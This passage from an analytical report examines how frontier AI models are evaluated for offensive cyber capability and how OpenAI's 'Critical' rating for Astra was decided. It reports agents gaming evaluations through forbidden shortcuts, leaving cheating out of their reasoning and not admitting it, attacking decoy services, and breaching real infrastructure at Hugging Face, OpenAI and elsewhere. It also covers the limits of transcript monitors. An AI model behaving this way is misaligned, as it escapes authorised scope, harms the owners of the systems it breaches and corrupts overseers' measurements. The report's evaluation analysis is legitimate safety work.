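| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

The newer test also has harder targets and gives no partial credit, so the size of Astra's drop from 100% doesn't measure contamination. All four models dropped, and Astra kept a larger share of its score than the other three did.

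On newer flaws, Astra succeeded roughly three to seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on which of Astra's two scores one uses and whether one allows for the turn limit that held Sol back. If Astra's lead came mainly from memory, it should have shrunk on these flaws. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it could not have learned about from public reports. Contamination may well have inflated the ExploitBench scores, but it does not explain Astra's lead.

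To measure contamination by itself, evaluators would need old and new flaws of similar difficulty, scored under the same rules. They could also include a model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. Any drop in that model's score from the old flaws to the new ones would reflect difficulty alone.

Testing on recent flaws rules out memorised answers only for a while, because later models will train on text from the summer of 2026. SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, should last longer because its developers wrote its 19 programs privately, so models have no published source code to memorise. Astra's high score on SRE-Bench is therefore good evidence of skill at reverse-engineering unfamiliar programs, though not at exploiting them.

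Tests can also give away answers while a model is taking them. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bound to a target, without being told how many did. Some early versions of its models worked out that only one did, because a label in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the models' transcripts and retired the test partly because of it.

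### Errors in the grader

A grader can also give a misleading result when the model has not used a memorised answer or a shortcut. In SEC-bench Pro, an agent must trigger a particular flaw, so the grader must identify which part of the source code caused a crash. OpenAI found that the public grader was not accurate enough at this, which produced what it calls an "error ceiling".

If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of valid answers, a perfect model would score 90%, and two strong models could differ by several points because of grading errors alone. Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only about six points on SEC-bench Pro, so errors of that size would matter.

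OpenAI added a second agent that reads the record of each attempt and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the crash. If so, the crash depended on the code in those files. OpenAI reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer.

The change makes scores harder to compare over time, because OpenAI used the public grader in its earlier system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new grader also relies on a model's judgement, so it needs to be compared with human verdicts, as ExploitGym's judges were.

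### How often do models try forbidden shortcuts?

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its security tests. The study defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope, or that the rules prohibit, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The word does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, but every model it examined tried to in some runs.

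The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If AISI ran the other models about as many times as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

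These are rates of attempts, so they do not mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them, though this review can catch only cheating that a reviewer would recognise.

AISI counted cheating attempts across many runs with a language model that reads each agent's reasoning and actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified. The monitor may still miss cases, so the true rates could be higher.

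Testers cannot rely on asking the models whether they cheated. The models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left out the cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases.

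One of the most serious attempts came in a task that AISI had misconfigured. The error made the task impossible to solve, so an agent that kept trying had only shortcuts left. The agent tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside and set off a security alert, but it did no damage.

### The Hugging Face incident

Unsolved tasks also contributed to a much more serious incident that month. Agents running ExploitGym inside OpenAI compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, but Astra was not involved.

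METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, independently analysed the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have no solution. The agents were looking for answers to tasks like these. Most had already obtained a correct flag by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check whether they had used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's in-house grader did not check this, so the extra effort did not raise their scores.

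This detail may also help explain why GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score almost doubled, to 25.95%, between the first published study and June 2026. GPT-5.5 would have scored 23.4% in the first study if flags captured by any route had counted. If the June scores came from OpenAI's in-house grader, the missing check for the assigned flaw could account for most of the difference. OpenAI's September results count only flags captured through the assigned flaw, and they come from an offline version of the benchmark that leaves fewer opportunities for shortcuts.

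AISI's *Incident Report* describes its own incident in late July, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine security test. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI's security team found the problem through unusual data transfers, which suggests that evaluators need to monitor their networks as well as read transcripts.

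### Testing for the same behaviour again

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would do something similar. It took some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks and placed a second flag outside the target, in a decoy service (a *honeypot*) that the agent had no permission to attack. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Both models ran without their production safeguards.

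OpenAI's other published figures for Sol range from 48.2% to 59.6%, while Astra's are all zero. In the version of the test that gave 59.6%, Sol captured the decoy flag in 53.0% of runs and solved the assigned task in 0.3%, while Astra solved the assigned task in 1.3%. A grader that accepted any flag would have scored Sol at about 53% and Astra at 1.3%, although Astra did slightly better at the assigned task.

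Astra's zero result is encouraging, but it covers only two planted services in one kind of test. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on similar decoys, though Astra's training penalises cheating in general. Astra also reasoned fairly often about whether the task was intentionally impossible, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in other settings.

AISI got a less reassuring result when it gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, that fell to 2 of 500.

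The drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests that many of these violations depended on unclear rules, which evaluators can easily clarify. But Astra often considered the scope of the task and went beyond it anyway. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

### Is a shortcut evidence of ability?

A shortcut invalidates the measurement. If a task would take a programmer ten hours and an agent finds the expected answer in the test's files, the agent has not shown that it can do the work. It might fail at a similar task in a company, where there is no stored answer to find. Shortcuts also make comparisons unfair, since an agent that follows the rules scores lower than an equally skilled agent that breaks them.

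The argument for giving some credit is strongest in security tests. An agent that notices a weakness nobody told it about, exploits it and uses the access to reach its goal has shown much of what these tests are designed to detect. OpenAI says capturing a decoy flag takes substantial effort, about as much as solving one of ExploitGym's easier tasks. Sol's 53% is therefore evidence of real exploitation skill, even though it deserves no credit on the assigned tasks. The agents that compromised Hugging Face showed abilities that their ExploitGym scores did not reflect at all.

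However, a model that takes no shortcuts may still have the skill to take them. OpenAI separately tested its monitoring by telling Astra to attack a decoy, and Astra succeeded in some runs. Astra's zero in the earlier test therefore reflects how it behaved there rather than a lack of skill. The number of successful shortcuts is also a poor way to rank models by ability, because it depends on both how readily they break rules and what openings a particular test contains.

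Whether a success counts also depends on the test. A configuration error in Zero Energy gave agents access they should not have had, but AISI still counted their successes because the range accepts any route to the goal. ExploitGym would reject a flag captured through a flaw other than the assigned one, even if the agent broke no rule.

### Counting the affected runs

METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. In June 2026 it found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness, so it published the model's 50% time horizon under three different rules.

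| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks, and discarding the runs left it with no data for several of them.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four legitimately, fails three and takes shortcuts on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the shortcuts as failures, 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes and 57% if the evaluator discards those tasks. Without shortcuts, the model would have solved between four and seven of the ten tasks. The 57% figure is right only if the model would have solved the three discarded tasks at the same rate as the other seven. If agents mostly take shortcuts when they are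 stuck, the model would probably have done worse on those three, and its success rate without shortcuts would be closer to 40%.

METR did not consider any of its three results a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes 270 hours hard to believe.

Counting shortcuts as failures is a sensible default for a test of a particular skill, if the evaluator also publishes how often the model attempted them and how often they worked. It is better to remove the shortcut, clarify the rules and rerun the affected tasks. AISI warns that outside evaluators may not have enough time for this if developers keep releasing models faster.

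## Which kind of result do safety thresholds rest on?

Developers have to decide what safeguards a model needs even when its measured abilities are as uncertain as GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which defines levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. In cybersecurity, the Critical level is above High.

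### Two conditions, either of which is enough

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating, either of which is sufficient. The table calls them the exploit condition and the operation condition, which are not OpenAI's terms.

| | Exploit condition | Operation condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds zero-days and develops working exploits "of all severity levels" | Devises and carries out a novel attack strategy from start to finish |
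| Targets | Many hardened, real-world critical systems | Hardened targets |
| What a person contributes | Nothing | A high-level goal |
| Closest kind of test | Exploitation tests that include discovery, on real software | Cyber ranges without a planted route |

The two conditions correspond roughly to the two kinds of test, but both require more than the standard versions measure. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the agent a known flaw, so even a perfect score would not meet the exploit condition. Finishing The Last Ones would not meet the operation condition either, because the attack, though long, is on a weakly defended network with a route that its builders put there.

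Neither condition mentions how long the work takes. OpenAI tests long software tasks mainly for a different part of the framework, which covers speeding up AI research. In one of those tests, models try to fix 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days. GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of them, which OpenAI still considered below its indicative threshold for High in that area. A longer METR time horizon would therefore not by itself change a model's cybersecurity rating, although the ability to complete long tasks also helps in a long attack.

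OpenAI used CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag tasks to test for the High level in cybersecurity. Both have since been retired because they were saturated. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and one of its models reached the Critical level about seven months later.

### The decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI cited recent advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity", along with expert assessments, but did not say which condition the model might meet.

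Before it had a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI made these first changes to its handling of the model because it could not rule out the capability, a conclusion that requires much less evidence than showing that the capability exists.

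The Critical designation followed on 1 September, two days before release. OpenAI said it gave the rating because Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This explanation paraphrases only the exploit condition. The announcement lists both conditions but doesn't specify which one Astra met.

The published evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI cited Astra's scores on ExploitBench and the benchmark's newer version. OpenAI's own experts then supervised longer tests on real products, and these tests come closest to what the exploit condition describes.

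In the expert-led tests, Astra received a target's source code and builds, some common research tools, and an instruction to compromise the target. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because a person normally directs an agent in this kind of work, such as by pointing it at a promising part of the program or stopping it from following a dead end.

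Astra produced a working exploit for a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build they had given it lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked it to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which it did in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system test differ slightly. According to the September announcement, Astra combined several vulnerabilities, but according to the system card, it found several and needed only one to complete the exploit. Either version is evidence that Astra meets the exploit condition, though combining flaws would be somewhat better evidence of planning.

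The browser exploit took 41 hours of work in total, so Astra needed persistence as well as technical skill. But compromising one computer is different from running an attack on an organisation. The only published September results on whole operations came from Irregular's scenarios, where Astra succeeded 59% of the time.

Two products also fall short of the "many" systems in the threshold's wording. OpenAI says it tested widely deployed software "including" the browser and the operating system, but it has withheld product names and does not give the number of targets or attempts. The threshold also sets no minimum number of systems. Astra's zero-days in Irregular's tests add some breadth, since they affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI still has to rely on its own judgement to conclude that these examples meet the condition.

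### What the December range added

AISI published the Zero Energy results three months after the designation. They supplied much of the missing evidence on whole operations, because both Astra models reached the goal without a planted route or human help.

The results also match OpenAI's ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, failed every attempt, while the two models rated Critical succeeded. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect a real difference, although three models from one developer are a small sample. AISI expects to test other developers' models.

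The range may satisfy the operation condition only in part, depending on what "end-to-end" and "hardened" mean. The agents began with internal access, so if an end-to-end attack includes breaking into the network, Zero Energy tested only the later part of one. The network's defences were also weaker than AISI had intended, so it may not count as hardened.

AISI still considers the results to support the Critical rating for both models, which seems reasonable. A model has to devise an attack to get through a network that experts tried to secure, and these models did so repeatedly. But someone who reads the operation condition strictly could ask for a run that starts outside the network and keeps all the intended defences on.

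### Did "hardened" mean the same thing?

Irregular seems to contradict OpenAI. It tested Astra for the same September release and concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both of OpenAI's conditions require hardened targets, so the two organisations are unlikely to both be right if they meant the same thing by "hardened" and tested comparable systems.

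They probably used it differently. Irregular does not define "fully hardened", and the tests differed in what protected each target.

| Test | Known gaps in the protection | What Astra achieved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first browser build | Lacked some protections of the public version | Broke out of the browser |
| OpenAI, official browser release | None reported | Broke out of the browser |
| OpenAI, operating system | None reported | Full control from an ordinary account |
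| Irregular, browser JavaScript engine | Content sandbox switched off | Ran code inside the affected process |
| Irregular, "fully hardened" targets | Not described | No successful attack |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Access error, some Windows protections off, missing updates | Control of the research systems |

The browser tests are the easiest to compare. In Irregular's test, Astra exploited a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but the sandbox that normally contains such attacks was switched off. Irregular notes that this exploit alone would not fully compromise an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's test, Astra escaped the sandbox, first in the weaker build and then in the official one. OpenAI's result is therefore stronger, though it may involve a different product.

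Budgets may explain part of the difference. OpenAI ran Astra with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are agents the main one can delegate work to. If all 64 had worked for the full 41 hours on the browser, they would have put in about 2,600 hours in total. Irregular's agents had no public internet access, and its assessment does not state a limit on time or tokens. Dozens of agents working for two days may be able to exploit a target that looks secure in a short run.

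The two organisations also asked different questions. OpenAI's experts chose a few important targets and looked for proof that Astra could compromise them. One success is enough to prove this, however many attempts failed. Irregular ran 226 challenges and reported how many Astra solved, which is a better guide to how often it succeeds.

The failures Irregular reported still count against any claim that Astra can routinely break into the best-protected systems. Astra solved none of the seven challenges rated Elite, although Irregular does not say whether these are the same as its fully hardened targets. Seven failures do not show that Astra cannot break into such targets, because they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 41% on similar challenges, by the same kind of calculation as for Zero Energy.

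Irregular showed that Astra could exploit many kinds of real systems, some of them with weakened protection. OpenAI showed that Astra could exploit at least two systems with strong protection. The exploit condition requires exploiting many hardened systems, and the published results come close to showing that Astra can do this but don't settle the question.

Irregular considers Astra a meaningful risk to real-world systems and does not say that OpenAI's rating is wrong. OpenAI, in turn, included Irregular's finding about hardened targets in its system card. The two disagree mostly about how much protection a target must have before it counts. OpenAI's experience with the first browser build suggests that even specialists find this hard to judge, since they noticed the missing protections only after Astra had broken in.

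### Should one condition be enough?

An either-or rule makes sense if a human attacker can supply whatever the model lacks. A criminal group that knows how to run an intrusion would gain a lot from a model that can only write exploits. A group with stolen passwords but few skilled staff might gain more from a model that can run the operation.

OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios fits this reasoning, although OpenAI does not present it as an argument for the rule. In one scenario, an exploit spreads by itself through a widely used system, and the exploit is most of the attack. The others, disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into international financial systems, would normally require a long operation. OpenAI asks whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money needed at each stage, for small groups as well as well-resourced ones.

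The rule also reduces the chance that a dangerous model gets a lower rating because one test failed to detect an ability. Suppose a model has both abilities and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the one it measures. If the errors are independent, the model would get the higher rating 96% of the time under a rule that requires either result, compared with 64% under a rule that requires both.

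An either-or rule also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of the models that lack the ability it measures, and the errors are independent, an either-or rule would wrongly flag 19% of models with neither ability, while a rule requiring both results would flag 1%. The gap would be smaller in practice, because models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on the other, and a badly chosen harness or budget could affect both.

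False alarms matter because the safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, limited access to its most advanced security abilities, and warned users that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. People who defend software also need to find flaws and show that they are serious. A rule that requires both abilities before safeguards apply would leave more models freely available to them.

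Requiring both abilities would make more sense if the only danger were a model acting alone, because the model would need to find a way in and carry out the rest of the attack without human help. OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by a model as the two routes to serious harm.

Even there, a strict rule could miss real danger. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High when some of its agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A model can evidently do harm without novel exploits or a hardened target, and so without meeting either of OpenAI's conditions.

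Both conditions also measure what a model can do unaided, not how much it helps a person. A model that gets stuck without an expert's hints would fail the kind of test OpenAI ran on the browser, yet it might save that expert weeks of work. OpenAI's threat scenarios account for such help, but the wording of the Critical threshold does not.

For Astra, the choice of rule mainly affected timing. The evidence published in September was strong on exploitation and much thinner on novel attacks against hardened networks. If OpenAI had required both capabilities and relied only on this evidence, it might have released Astra with a High rating and reconsidered in December. An either-or rule seems better when the purpose is to have safeguards in place before release. However, OpenAI's ratings would be more informative if it said which condition each model met, because a model that can write exploits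 may need different safeguards from one that can break into networks autonomously.

### From test networks to real organisations

On the day AISI published its results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh, says the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

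The NCSC warned against reading the range result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, KBY Technologies' news report on the response. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It was most concerned about organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the NCSC's more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework.

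If a model can take over a network that experts have secured, it can probably take over many poorly secured ones. But this comparison holds only when the attacker is already inside the network and nobody is trying to stop the attack.

Defenders could make a large difference to a model's success rate. If a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would go unnoticed about 45% of the time, compared with about 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. Both models succeeded in every attempt on the undefended range, but GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra against this hypothetical team.

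The NCSC expects that such attacks would probably be detectable. As KBY Technologies points out, this helps only if somebody responds in time.

Much of the NCSC's advice concerns internet-facing systems. The NCSC wants organisations to disconnect what does not need to be online, monitor the rest continuously and install fixes "within hours (rather than days)". Zero Energy did not test entry through such systems, but the advice is still a reasonable response to the result, since keeping an attacker out may be easier than stopping one who is already inside.

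The NCSC also thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. It expects openly available models to reach a comparable level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind the best models. At that point, OpenAI's safeguards on its own service would no longer limit who can use such abilities.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a paper by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on using AI in government cyber defence, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. It adds that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities. The same caution applies to tests of whether models can exploit vulnerabilities.

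Records of actual attacks are also hard to interpret. In September, Martin reported record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), published on 3 November, again reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected that to change because AI could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

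Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Many used cheap open models or illegally resold access, along with agent software written for authorised security testing. The NCSC said that AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and let them work on a larger scale and at lower cost.

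These attacks provide little evidence about Astra's ability to exploit hardened systems, because they did not require it. But they suggest that persistence and low cost can make a model dangerous well before it can write a new browser exploit. An organisation with old, unpatched systems could be at risk from models that would score poorly on ExploitGym and fail Zero Energy every time.
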